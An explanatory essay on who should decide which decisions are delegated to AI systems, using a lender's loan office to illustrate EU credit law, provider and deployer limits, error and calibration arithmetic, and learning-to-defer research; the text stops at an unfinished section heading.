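# Who decides which decisions are safe to hand to AI systems

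## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Delegation to an AI system means giving it the authority to decide or act, not just to advise. A lender delegates when its software approves a loan application that no employee has read. Someone must first judge that software can safely make this kind of decision. That judgement is the boundary decision, the decision about which decisions an AI system may make.

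Ordinary lending decisions and boundary decisions are easy to confuse because they concern the same loans. A lender makes an ordinary decision when it chooses whether to lend a nurse €4,000 for a car, and a boundary decision when it chooses whether software may settle car loans of that size without an employee. It makes thousands of ordinary decisions a year, each based on an applicant's file, but makes the boundary decision perhaps once, with no file to consult. A wrong lending decision results in one bad loan or unfair refusal, while a wrong boundary decision affects every application the software handles until someone notices.

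*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) makes a similar distinction for research teams of people and AI systems, separating who performs an activity from who holds authority over the consequential choices in it. It treats changing an authorisation rule as another action over which someone must hold authority. So someone must also have authority over which decisions are handed to AI systems, and people disagree about who that should be.

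### One loan office, four places where the boundary lies

A lender in an EU country that wants software to handle applications for consumer credit must follow the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Article 18 requires the lender to assess thoroughly whether an applicant can repay, and bars it from using social networks as a source. The article allows the assessment to involve automated processing of personal data, but the applicant can then demand a clear explanation from the lender, give their own point of view, and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender turns the applicant down, it must say so without delay, disclose that the assessment was automated, and explain how to contest it.

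On its plain meaning, the word "involves" extends the right to cases where the software only produced a score and an employee made the decision. Muller, in slides for the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the right as broader than the protection in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The rules took effect on 20 November 2026, according to a Cyprus News Agency report by Πιτσιλλούδης (2026), *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών στις πιστώσεις*. But a directive works through national statutes, and as late as October Brussels was giving Spain two months to adapt its own, according to the headline of Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). Global Relay noted that the proposal for the EU's AI Act already treated credit-scoring systems as high-risk.

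The provider, the company that develops the software and puts it on the market, also limits which decisions a lender can hand to the system, through the product's design and contract terms. If the provider trained the model on personal loans below €10,000, for example, its terms may exclude mortgages and business credit. It may also have built the product so that no money leaves the bank until an employee presses a button. A lender that wants to hand over more has to find another product or persuade the provider to change this one.

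The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, then sets its own policy. Here the deployer is the lender, which may decide that software can settle only loans up to €5,000 for salaried applicants. Banking supervisors expect a policy of this sort. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has issued guidelines on loan origination that cover the use of automated models in credit decisions. Lenders should specify how they use such models by type of credit and borrower, according to the consultancy summary in Management Solutions' *Publication alert*. Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* records that they should also document how model outputs are used in decisions and monitor how automated decisions affect the quality of the loan book.

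The last line is drawn only when the system is running. The nurse's application satisfies the law, the contract and the lender's policy, but one payslip is illegible and the software's confidence is low, so the system passes the file to a loan officer. Passing a single case to a person is called deferral, and the rule that determines which cases to pass is called a deferral rule. This rule is often a trained model itself.

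Each of these lines can normally only narrow what the earlier ones leave open. They also rest on different knowledge. Lawmakers have never seen the lender's applicants. The provider has the model's test results but may know little about this lender's applicants. The lender knows its customers but often doesn't know the training data. The deferral rule can use everything in the applicant's file but nothing outside it. Much of the argument about who should set the boundary is about which of these gaps in knowledge does the most harm.

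### Advice, approval and deciding alone

Software can take part in a lending decision in three ways. It can advise the loan officer by providing a score, leaving the decision to the officer. It can prepare a complete decision that takes effect once the officer confirms it. Or it can decide alone, and the applicant gets an answer before any employee knows about the application.

The officer formally keeps the authority in the first two arrangements, but keeping it in practice depends on being able to use it. Zheng and colleagues count human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may take the blame for outcomes they could not really control. An officer with forty seconds per file and a target to meet is probably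 in that position. Advice has a similar weakness, because an actor that controls which options reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without formal power over it. If the software puts thirty files at the top of the pile and the officer gets through thirty a day, the ranking in effect causes the rest to be refused, or at least postponed.

Engineers were working out which tasks to give to machines long before there was AI to delegate to. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked what pilots and controllers should do and what they should leave to machines. They observed that deciding to build a machine for an operation usually implies a "prior decision" that the machine can do the job better, faster or more reliably, and that engineers had few rules for making that prior decision. So they listed what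 people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

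They qualified these lists by saying that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build later. That was wise, since software now does much of what the lists assigned to humans, especially pattern recognition. Anyone who draws a boundary by comparing abilities has to redraw it whenever the machines improve.

Fitts and colleagues also concluded that people are poor monitors. People with little to do for long stretches become bored and inattentive, sometimes fall asleep, and cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have followed the traffic in the minutes before it. Fitts and colleagues therefore proposed reversing the usual arrangement so that machines would monitor people and block violations of basic safety rules, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, warned in the foreword that readers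 might dispute the claim that people are poor monitors, and added that research could settle it.

Half a century later, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) gave engineers a more precise tool. They split a task into four stages and allowed a different level of automation at each. Zheng and colleagues list the stages as information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The levels came from a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s. At step one the person does everything. At step four the computer suggests one option, at step five it carries out that option if the person approves, and at step six the person has a limited time to veto it. At step ten the computer decides and acts without involving the person at all.

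The loan office shows why the stages matter. Software might fetch the bank statements and compute a default risk with no human help, wait for an officer to approve its proposed decision, and then pay out the money automatically. Asking whether this office "uses AI to grant loans" isn't useful, because the answer differs by stage. The meaning of "approval" also depends on the step of the scale. At step six, the software proceeds unless the officer vetoes the decision in time, so failing to respond counts as approval.

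### Counting errors

Most arguments for delegation begin with the software's error rate, but a single error rate doesn't distinguish between the two ways a check on the software can fail. Suppose the software makes 1,000 loan decisions, of which 950 are right and 50 wrong. Before a decision reaches the applicant, a check either releases it or passes the case to an officer. The check can fail by releasing a wrong decision or by passing a right one to the officer.

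| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check releases the decision | 855 | 10 |
| Check passes the case to an officer | 95 | 40 |

The 10 wrong decisions that the check missed are false negatives, because it reported no problem where there was one. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that the check misses, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The 95 sound decisions that it sent to an officer are false positives, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it sends to an officer, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. The same arithmetic applies to an AI checker, a model that decides whether another model's proposed action may go ahead without a person reviewing it.

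Making the same check stricter lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. The strictest setting sends every file to an officer, so the check misses nothing but the lender has delegated nothing, while the loosest setting releases every file. Choosing a setting between these extremes determines how much the lender delegates, even if it looks like a technical parameter.

The officer's work also depends on how common errors are, not just on the two rates. In the table, the officer receives 135 files, of which 40 contain a mistake. If the software improves until only 10 of its 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the check stays the same, the officer receives 107 files, of which 8 contain a mistake, or about one in thirteen. Better software therefore makes the work duller, which was Fitts and colleagues' concern about human monitors.

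Many checks rely on the software's stated confidence, so it matters how well calibrated the software is, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Suppose the lender lets software decide alone whenever its confidence is 90%, and 200 files meet that condition. If the software is well calibrated, the lender should expect about 20 errors. If only 150 of the 200 decisions are right, there are 50 errors, and the lender could not have known this from the confidence figures. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend towards overconfidence. Good calibration is also not enough by itself, because a system that is right in 95% of cases and reports 95% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures are useless for picking out the doubtful files.

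All this assumes that someone can eventually tell which decisions were wrong. A lender eventually sees which borrowers default, but an applicant whom the software wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay, so the refusal never appears in the statistics as a mistake.

### What "safe" can mean

When people call a delegation safe, they sometimes mean that it has a low error rate. Some care more about the worst error than the average one, and would rather have forty applicants wait a day needlessly than one family take on a debt it can never pay off. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "criticality" for the severity of the consequences if the task goes wrong.

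Others look at whether anyone can undo the damage. The same framework asks for tighter control over irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than over reversible ones, such as drafting it. In lending, a wrong "yes" is harder for the lender to take back than a wrong "no", even if the two are equally common. An applicant can ask for a review of a refusal, but under the European Union's credit directive a lender may not later cancel or change a loan to the borrower's detriment because it carried out the assessment incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

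Safety can also mean that a particular person or company is answerable for the outcome and has to explain it and put right any harm. Or it can mean that the person affected can appeal, which Article 18 provides for. Neither changes the error rate by itself. A lender could use very accurate software with no one answerable for its decisions, or handle appeals promptly and generously while using mediocre software.

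This is why two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about which decisions are safe to hand over. Two managers at the lender might read the same audit of 1,000 small-loan applications, in which the software made 20 errors and the loan officers made 30 on the same applications. One manager wants to delegate because ten more applicants would get the right decision. The other points out that 18 of the software's errors were refusals of self-employed people, out of only 40 in the sample, while the officers' errors were spread more or less randomly. Delegating would mean wrongly refusing nearly half of the self-employed applicants in order to make fewer errors with everyone else. Both managers accept these figures, so a larger audit would make the numbers more precise without settling their disagreement.

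### Who should decide, and where the answers part

There are four main views on who should decide which decisions to hand to an AI system. The first is that a trained deferral rule should send each case to either the system or a person, because a case's difficulty often becomes clear only when the case arrives. The second is that the deployer should choose, because it knows its own work and bears many of the consequences. The third is that the provider should classify its own product into a legal risk category, with a public authority supervising. The fourth is that lawmakers should reserve some decisions for people, however well software performs on them.

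All four mechanisms already operate in the loan office. The dispute is over how much each should decide and which should prevail when they conflict, and it depends largely on four questions.

A deferral rule depends on the system being able to tell which cases it will get wrong. If it cannot, the rule will release the files that an officer most needed to see. A deployer that relies on human approval assumes that people enforce the boundary better than an AI checker does, despite the doubts that Fitts and colleagues raised in 1951. Companies that classify their own systems may do so incorrectly, because a stricter category costs them money.

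The fourth question is whether using AI to choose what to delegate makes trust circular, with people relying on an AI system because of a judgement that depends on that system or a similar one. Suppose the lender asks a language model which kinds of loan its software can safely handle, and the model and the software learned from much the same data. If both misjudge self-employed applicants, their errors are correlated, meaning that they occur on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The model will then recommend delegating the loans that the software gets wrong.

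## The view that a trained rule should route each case

Supporters of trained deferral rules think a model should decide whether software or a person handles each case, after being trained on records of who got which cases right. They object to handing over whole categories of work, as a lender does when it lets software settle every car loan up to €5,000 for salaried applicants. Some small loans are hard to judge and many large ones are easy, so any category will include files that the software gets wrong and leave out files that it would get right.

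The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. They compared the diagnoses of individual doctors and a neural network with a verdict that several doctors had reached by discussing each image. The doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4%. The network made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but on about 5% a doctor was less likely than the network to be wrong. Splitting the images optimally between the two lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, which is better than a hospital would do if it compared only the averages and gave every image to the network.

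Part of the gain came from the doctors' time this freed. If doctors can provide 1,000 readings for 1,000 images and the network takes 600 of the images, the other 400 can have two or three readings each. Raghu and colleagues calculated this from grades that doctors had already given, not from a trial in a working clinic. Still, their work shows how an algorithm can beat doctors on average and be the wrong choice for some patients. Raghu and colleagues call the choice of which cases to automate a "meta-decision". This is the same boundary decision, but here a rule makes it separately for each file.

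### Abstaining when confidence is low

The oldest rule of this kind takes account only of the machine. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an item. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and declining costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability of the class that the system thinks most likely. If the system answers, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs 1 − p on average. Declining always costs c. The system should therefore decline when 1 − p is greater than c, which is the same as

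p < 1 − c.

With c at 0.15, for instance, the system answers only if it is at least 85% confident.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it stops being optimal when the estimates of p contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The rule also uses the same c for every file, which is a problem for a loan office. When the software declines to decide a file, it goes to a loan officer, who may also get it wrong and is probably better at some files than at others. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which deals with passing cases from one model to another, points out that deferring on confidence alone assumes the second decision-maker is equally likely to err on every case.

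### Comparing the software with the person

In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a skin cancer detection model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model passes these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

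The derivation changes in one place. Let m(x) be the model's chance of being right on case x, and h(x) the person's. The cost c now covers only the price of consulting the person, since h(x) already accounts for the person's mistakes. Leaving the case with the model costs 1 − m(x) on average, and deferring costs 1 − h(x) + c. Deferral is cheaper when

h(x) − c > m(x).

The system should defer when the person's chance of being right, minus the penalty for asking, exceeds the model's. If the person were equally good at every case, h(x) would be constant and the rule would reduce to a fixed confidence threshold. Madras and colleagues proved that Chow's setting is the special case in which the person's expected loss never varies.

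They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients. Data on real decisions were hard to get, so they simulated the human decision-makers with other models that received an extra piece of information. In one test they flipped 30% of the simulated person's answers about one subgroup (younger defendants in one dataset, men in the other), which made that person less accurate overall than the model. A model trained to defer sent the person fewer cases from that subgroup and more from the rest, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the person alone. The result is encouraging, although a weakness tied to one demographic group is much easier to learn than the errors of an actual loan officer.

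### A thousand loan files

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications. Some are routine, with complete papers and a steady income. Others are ambiguous because the applicant can only just afford the loan, and officers tend to judge these inconsistently. The rest are unusual, such as those from people who have just returned from years abroad, and an officer can learn a good deal about these applicants by phone.

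| Kind of file | Number | Software right | Officers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 96% (576 files) | 94% (564 files) |
| Ambiguous | 300 | 80% (240 files) | 72% (216 files) |
| Unusual | 100 | 88% (88 files) | 97% (97 files) |
| All | 1,000 | 904 files | 877 files |

The software alone gets 904 files right and the officers alone get 877. Suppose too that the software is well calibrated for each kind of file, so it reports 80% confidence in the ambiguous ones. If the lender defers whenever confidence is below 85%, the 300 ambiguous files go to the officers, who are worse at those than the software. The total drops from 904 to 880 (576 + 216 + 88), so the lender would have done better to let the software decide every file.

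In this example, no confidence threshold beats letting the software decide every file, even though its confidence figures match its actual accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, the software also hands the unusual files to the officers, and the total is 889. Above 96%, the officers get every file and the total is 877. A careful lender might set the threshold at the officers' own overall accuracy, 87.7%. The total would then be 880 again, because the software's 88% on unusual files is just above that threshold.

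The learned rule compares the two columns instead. It leaves the routine and ambiguous files with the software and defers only the 100 unusual ones, a third as many as the 85% threshold needed. The total is 576 + 240 + 97, or 913.

The figure of 913 depends on the rule recognising unusual files without error. Each ambiguous file that it mistakenly sends to an officer reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.08, so 113 such mistakes would cancel the gain of nine. Whether a system can pick out the right files this reliably is a disputed empirical question.

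The comparison so far has left out the cost of the officers' time. If a review costs the lender €10 and a wrong decision costs it €200, then c is 0.05. For an unusual file, the officer's figure drops from 0.97 to 0.92, which still exceeds the software's 0.88, so the rule defers to the officer. If reviews take twice as long and cost €20, c rises to 0.10 and the officer's figure falls to 0.87. The rule then stops deferring any files, even though the officers are as skilled as before and the software has not improved.

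The value of c sets how many reviews the lender will accept to prevent one error, up to twenty at c = 0.05 and up to ten at c = 0.10. In the example, 100 reviews prevent nine errors, or about eleven reviews per error, so the lender would choose review at 0.05 but not at 0.10. The decision changes at c = 0.09.

### Training the rule

In practice, the lender has to estimate m(x) and h(x) from past files, the right answers, and the answers that officers gave. The obvious way, and roughly what Raghu and colleagues did, is to train one model on the task and another to predict when officers err, then compare the two for each new file.

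Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, objected that this trains the first model on every kind of file, including those it will never have to decide. A model of limited size may then use capacity on cases that a person handles well. They trained both parts at once by treating deferral as an extra class. For a lending decision, the network has three outputs: approve, refuse and defer. It turns its scores into shares that add up to 1 and picks the option with the largest share.

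What remains is to find a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. The count of wrong decisions won't do, because a tiny change in the network usually leaves the count unchanged, so it gives training no direction. Mozannar and Sontag used a smooth substitute:

loss = −log(share of the correct class) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

The first term shrinks as the network gives a larger share to the correct answer. The second shrinks as the network gives a larger share to deferring, but it applies only to files that the person got right. Because the shares must add up to 1, the network can't minimize both terms at once on those files. On files that the person got wrong, the network is trained only to give the correct answer.

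The average loss is smallest when each class gets a share equal to its true probability divided by 1 + h(x), and "defer" gets h(x) divided by 1 + h(x). For an unusual file where approval is right with probability 0.88 and the officer is right with probability 0.97, approval gets 0.88/1.97, or about 0.45, refusal gets 0.06 and deferral gets 0.49, so the file goes to the officer. For an ambiguous file where those probabilities are 0.80 and 0.72, approval gets 0.47 and deferral 0.42, so the software decides the case. The option with the largest share is always the one that the learning-to-defer rule picks when c is zero. Statisticians call such a substitute loss consistent, because minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the count of errors. The loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent, and when Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of it on an image task, the network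 learned never to defer.

They also tested their loss with answers from real people, using small photographs that crowdworkers had labelled. A simulated average annotator got 95.2% of the images right, and was better at horses than at cats. Together, the annotator and a network trained with the new loss got 96.3% right. The network classified only about half of the images itself, and was right on 99.2% of those. The two-model method reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

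A consistency guarantee applies to a network that can represent any function and has unlimited data. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) instead studies linear models, which separate cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. It proves that even when some pair of model and deferral rule makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The paper also introduces an exact method for moderately sized problems and a new loss function for larger ones.

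Adding a positive c to the loss during training makes the network worse at the underlying task, according to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), because it blurs the distinction between the correct class and the others. *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) proposed training the model first and fitting the deferral rule afterwards. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the rule for that case: defer when the finished model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than c. A lender that buys its software usually cannot retrain it, so fitting the rule afterwards is likely to be its only option.

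### Several officers and a limited day

With a team, the rule has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) derived that the software should keep a case if it is more likely to be right than every person on the team, and otherwise send it to the person most likely to be right. The paper extended Mozannar and Sontag's loss by adding one "defer" output for each person. In an experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), three groups of annotators were each good at different kinds of image, and the learned rule directed images towards the better-suited group.

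Verma and colleagues also found a flaw in the extended loss. It estimates an officer's accuracy by dividing the "defer" share by what is left over, so a share of 0.49 implies an officer who is right about 96% of the time. But a trained network can produce a share of 0.6, which would imply an accuracy of 150%. In a team, an error in one person's estimate also spreads to everyone else's. They proposed an alternative loss that estimates each person's accuracy separately and keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, although they found trade-offs between the two losses in practice.

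None of this limits how many files a person receives. If one officer is better than the software and all the other officers at everything, the rule sends that officer all 1,000 files. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the job into three parts. One model does the task, a second predicts how likely each analyst is to be right on each case, and an optimiser assigns the whole batch to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The second model needs only one analyst's answer for each past case, which is all that most organisations have. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine artificial analysts, this method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods.

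Alves and colleagues argue against Mozannar and Sontag's main idea, which was to train the model and the deferral rule together. A model that has learned to leave unusual files to people will be especially bad at judging those files. If half the staff are ill, the software has to decide them anyway. For a loan office, this seems a good reason to accept a slightly less efficient division of labour.

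Raghu and colleagues treated staff time as a fixed budget for a batch of cases. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), cases arrive one at a time and wait in a queue for an expert. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so the best rule is Chow's, but with a c that changes because the cost of deferring a case includes the delay it adds for later ones. Suppose a wrong answer costs €200. With an empty queue, deferring might cost €10, and the software defers any case below 95% confidence. With a long queue, deferring might cost €50, and the threshold falls to 75%. An applicant whose file gets 80% confidence would therefore see an officer if the queue were empty but be judged by software if it were long. This may well be the best use of the officers' time, but it would be awkward to explain to the applicant.

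People's accuracy also changes over the day, but Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most deferral methods treat it as fixed. Staff turnover is a related difficulty, because the rule may have to send cases to people who were not in its training data. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists work on this problem.

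### When neither party knows enough alone

All these rules give each case to one decision-maker. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that this wastes knowledge that the person and the software could combine. Their proof uses a situation like this one. A file has four possible right answers: approve, approve a smaller sum, require a guarantor, or refuse. The answer depends on two yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Only the software has worked out whether the applicant's balance is stable, and only the officer knows, from a telephone call, whether the employer will renew the applicant's contract. Either fact alone leaves two answers open, so each party is right half the time, and no way of routing files between them can do better. If the officer tells the software about the contract, the software is right every time.

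This approach, called learning to ask, uses two models, a standard one and an enriched one that also takes in whatever the person supplies. The system asks the person when the extra information should reduce the expected loss by more than a threshold, which depends on how many questions the budget allows. Learning to defer is the special case in which the enriched model copies the person's answer.

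The experimental evidence is weaker than the proof. On about 4,400 chest X-rays, learning to ask did no better than deferral when the simulated doctor supplied only a verdict. It did up to about 5% better when the input was the share of doctors who had reported each of four conditions. But at least three doctors had read each image, so no single doctor could have provided this input. The largest gain also came when the system consulted the doctors on 90% of the images, which left little delegated to the system alone.

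Defenders of deferral already had a reason for letting one party decide. Mozannar and colleagues note that people who receive an AI system's second opinion rely on it too much when it is wrong, and that such pairs rarely do better than the person or the system alone. This is a good argument against showing officers the software's verdict before they decide, but a weaker one against learning to ask, where the officer gives information to the software and need not see any verdict.

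Learning to ask has another drawback, however, because the software makes the final decision on every file and the officer only supplies facts. Under deferral, the officers in the example still decide 100 of the 1,000 applications, while under learning to ask they decide none, no matter how often the software consults them. That is acceptable to people who want a boundary only for the sake of accuracy, but not to those who want some decisions to stay with people.

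### What people still have to choose

Before a deferral rule can route cases, someone has to decide what counts as a loss, what a review costs, which answers are right and which cases to include. Small changes to any of these choices can greatly shift which cases go to the AI system.

The example counted every wrong decision as one error. A lender might instead weight errors by their severity, as doctors generally do when they treat a missed disease as worse than a false alarm. It might also mind the software's errors more than its officers', perhaps because they are harder to notice and correct. To allow for this, Raghu and colleagues multiply the algorithm's errors by a number, λ. If λ is 1.6 in the example and officers' time is free, the software's 4% error rate on routine files counts as 6.4%, against the officers' 6%, and its 20% on ambiguous files counts as 32%, against 28%. Every file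 then goes to a person, and the lender gets 877 right instead of 913. In the eye study, some images would still go to the network even if λ were very large, because the researchers could identify a group, 44% of the total, on which the network made no errors.

A loss that counts only errors can also hide who suffers them. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral with a classifier that screened tweets for hate speech. They measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated person, but it rose to 0.45 when a rule combined the two by comparing their confidences. Their own method did not do significantly better. Madras and colleagues add a fairness term to the loss, but someone still has to choose which groups to compare and how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

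The cost c depends on whose losses the lender counts. With reviews at €10 and errors at €200, c was 0.05 and 100 applicants saw an officer. But much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant, who does not get the car. If the lender counts only its own losses and puts an error at €100, c doubles to 0.10 and nobody sees an officer, even though the formula and the data are the same.

The rule also learns from labels, the answers marked as correct. In the eye study, the network learned from individual doctors' grades, and the researchers kept verdicts reached by discussion for a smaller set of test images. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a consensus among three or more radiologists. A lender could use repayment or its senior staff's verdicts as labels. If it uses the verdicts, the rule will favour whichever officers agree with the senior staff, whether or not the loans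 are repaid. Repayment is a better standard, but it is missing for everyone the software refused, and a rule that later retrains on its own cases will have the same gap in its data.

A lender can cap the proportion of cases that go to people, and Mozannar and colleagues show how to write such a cap into the training problem. It can also decide that some files never reach the rule. Someone has to keep mortgage applications away from a network trained on car loans, because the network will still produce three shares for a mortgage, and "approve" may well be the largest.

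## The view that the organisation using the system should decide

People who hold this view want the organisation using the system to make the choices that a deferral rule leaves open, as part of a deliberate policy on what to delegate.

Their best argument is that the organisation knows its own customers and staff. A lender knows that its spring applications come largely from seasonal workers, that one branch has three new loan officers, and that customers who miss a payment in August usually catch up in September. A provider that sells the same software to forty banks doesn't know this, and neither does a legislator. A deferral rule might capture some of it, but only from files that have already gone wrong.

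The lender also bears the consequences of its mistakes, through bad loans, complaints and fines, so it has a reason to set the limits carefully. It can change them quickly too. If errors rise on Monday, it can cut the software's limit from €5,000 to €2,000 on Tuesday, while a provider would need a new release and a parliament a new statute. Tomašev and colleagues lean towards this view when they call for professions or institutions to set policies that define delegation boundaries according to the sensitivity of the task.

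This view assumes that organisations actually decide. In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, Bara (2026) describes organisations as improvising from day to day. Some teams delegate too little and waste what the software can do, while others delegate too much and let unreviewed work reach customers. Bara complains that nobody notices either mistake until the consequences appear.

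### From a list of decisions to a written limit

A lender that wants to do better can start by listing its decisions separately, because "lending" is too broad to delegate or withhold as a whole. It then rates each decision by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. For four decisions, the result might look like this.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can the lender reverse it? | Arrangement |
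|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing payslip | A day's delay | Yes | Software acts alone |
| Approve a car loan | A debt the customer can't repay | Rarely | Software acts alone up to €5,000, for salaried applicants |
| Refuse a car loan | The applicant goes without a car | Yes, if the applicant asks for a review | Software proposes, officer confirms |
| Send an overdue account to debt collectors | A damaged credit record | Only in part | Officer decides |

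The ratings don't determine the last column. An approval is harder to reverse than a refusal, but the software may approve alone here because the lender has capped the amount it can lose on any one file. The lender might also limit approvals to fifty a day, so that a fault can't affect a thousand files overnight. Programmers make similar choices when they decide which commands a coding agent may run without asking.

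Tomašev and colleagues suggest matching the software's permissions to these ratings. It could hold standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it would get access only for as long as a task requires it, with a person approving where appropriate. They also want automatic circuit breakers that withdraw permissions when a system's record suddenly worsens.

The lender then names an owner. The first principle of Bara's framework is that every AI output has a named human owner, because otherwise a review after a failure finds nobody responsible. The owner also needs the authority to stop the system. Zheng and colleagues point out that a critic in a research team may spot a problem without having the authority to stop the work, and a loan manager who can see the error reports but cannot switch the software off is in the same position.

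The last step is to revisit the limits on fixed dates and after an incident. A long run without incidents is a poor reason to skip a review because, as Bara observes, polished AI output tends to receive less scrutiny than human work, and reviewers lose skill as they practise less. Bara calls this an adoption paradox, in which the discipline that would reveal a system's failures becomes harder to justify the better the system seems to work. The framework has been illustrated with a scenario but has not had a field trial so far.

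### What makes people willing to delegate

Ratings of harm and reversibility leave out much of what people care about when they hand work over. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) proposes four factors. Motivation covers whether a person enjoys the task, wants to master it or thinks it valuable. Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes, and the person's confidence in their own ability. Risk combines the chance of failure, the damage a failure would do and the need to hold someone accountable. Trust combines the machine's perceived ability, its ability to explain itself, and the belief that it will act in the person's interests.

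They then asked American crowdworkers about 100 tasks, from cleaning a house to diagnosing cancer. Each respondent rated one task on these factors and chose how much of it to delegate, from 1 (a person does it alone) through 2 (a person leads and AI assists) and 3 (AI leads and a person assists) to 4 (AI does it alone). Each task received about ten responses, half about doing the task oneself and half about asking someone else to do it. The most common choice was 2, and no task averaged 3.5 or more. Diagnosing flu averaged 2.4 and explaining a cancer diagnosis to the patient 1.4. Respondents thought reading a bedtime story to one's child was less risky than scheduling a business meeting, but the story averaged 1.8 and the meeting 3, which suggests that motivation can outweigh risk.

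Belief in the machine's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with a correlation of 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. None of the three risk components had a statistically significant correlation with willingness to delegate after Lubars and Tan corrected for multiple tests.

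If managers think like these respondents, they will delegate whatever they believe the software is good at and give less weight to what happens when it fails, which is a reason to make them write the stakes down. But the correlations are weaker evidence about trust than they appear. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the work, warned that respondents could easily have read "I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task" as asking whether to delegate it. In that case, the survey partly measured the same opinion twice. The survey also recorded what people would like, so it can't show which delegations would have turned out well.

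### Handing over authority and keeping someone accountable

The four factors help a person choose tasks. Tomašev and colleagues, who treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, also consider what the deployer must arrange before delegating. The deployer needs a way to check the work, so they propose dividing a task until someone can verify each piece, and delegating only then. A lender can verify that software copied a salary correctly from a payslip by comparing two numbers. It has no such check for whether an applicant is reliable, so under this rule it would have to break that judgement into parts it can test or keep it with an officer.

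Accountability becomes harder to trace when one system passes work to another. Suppose the lender's software hires an outside agent to verify employment, and that agent uses a third system to read bank statements. If the third system misreads a statement, the applicant doesn't know that system exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party answer to the one before it for everything done further down the chain. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for what follows or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An AI agent's acceptance of liability is only meaningful if a company backs it and can pay. The paper offers a design for this framework but no experiments to show that such contracts would work.

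### A Canadian benefits system, question by question

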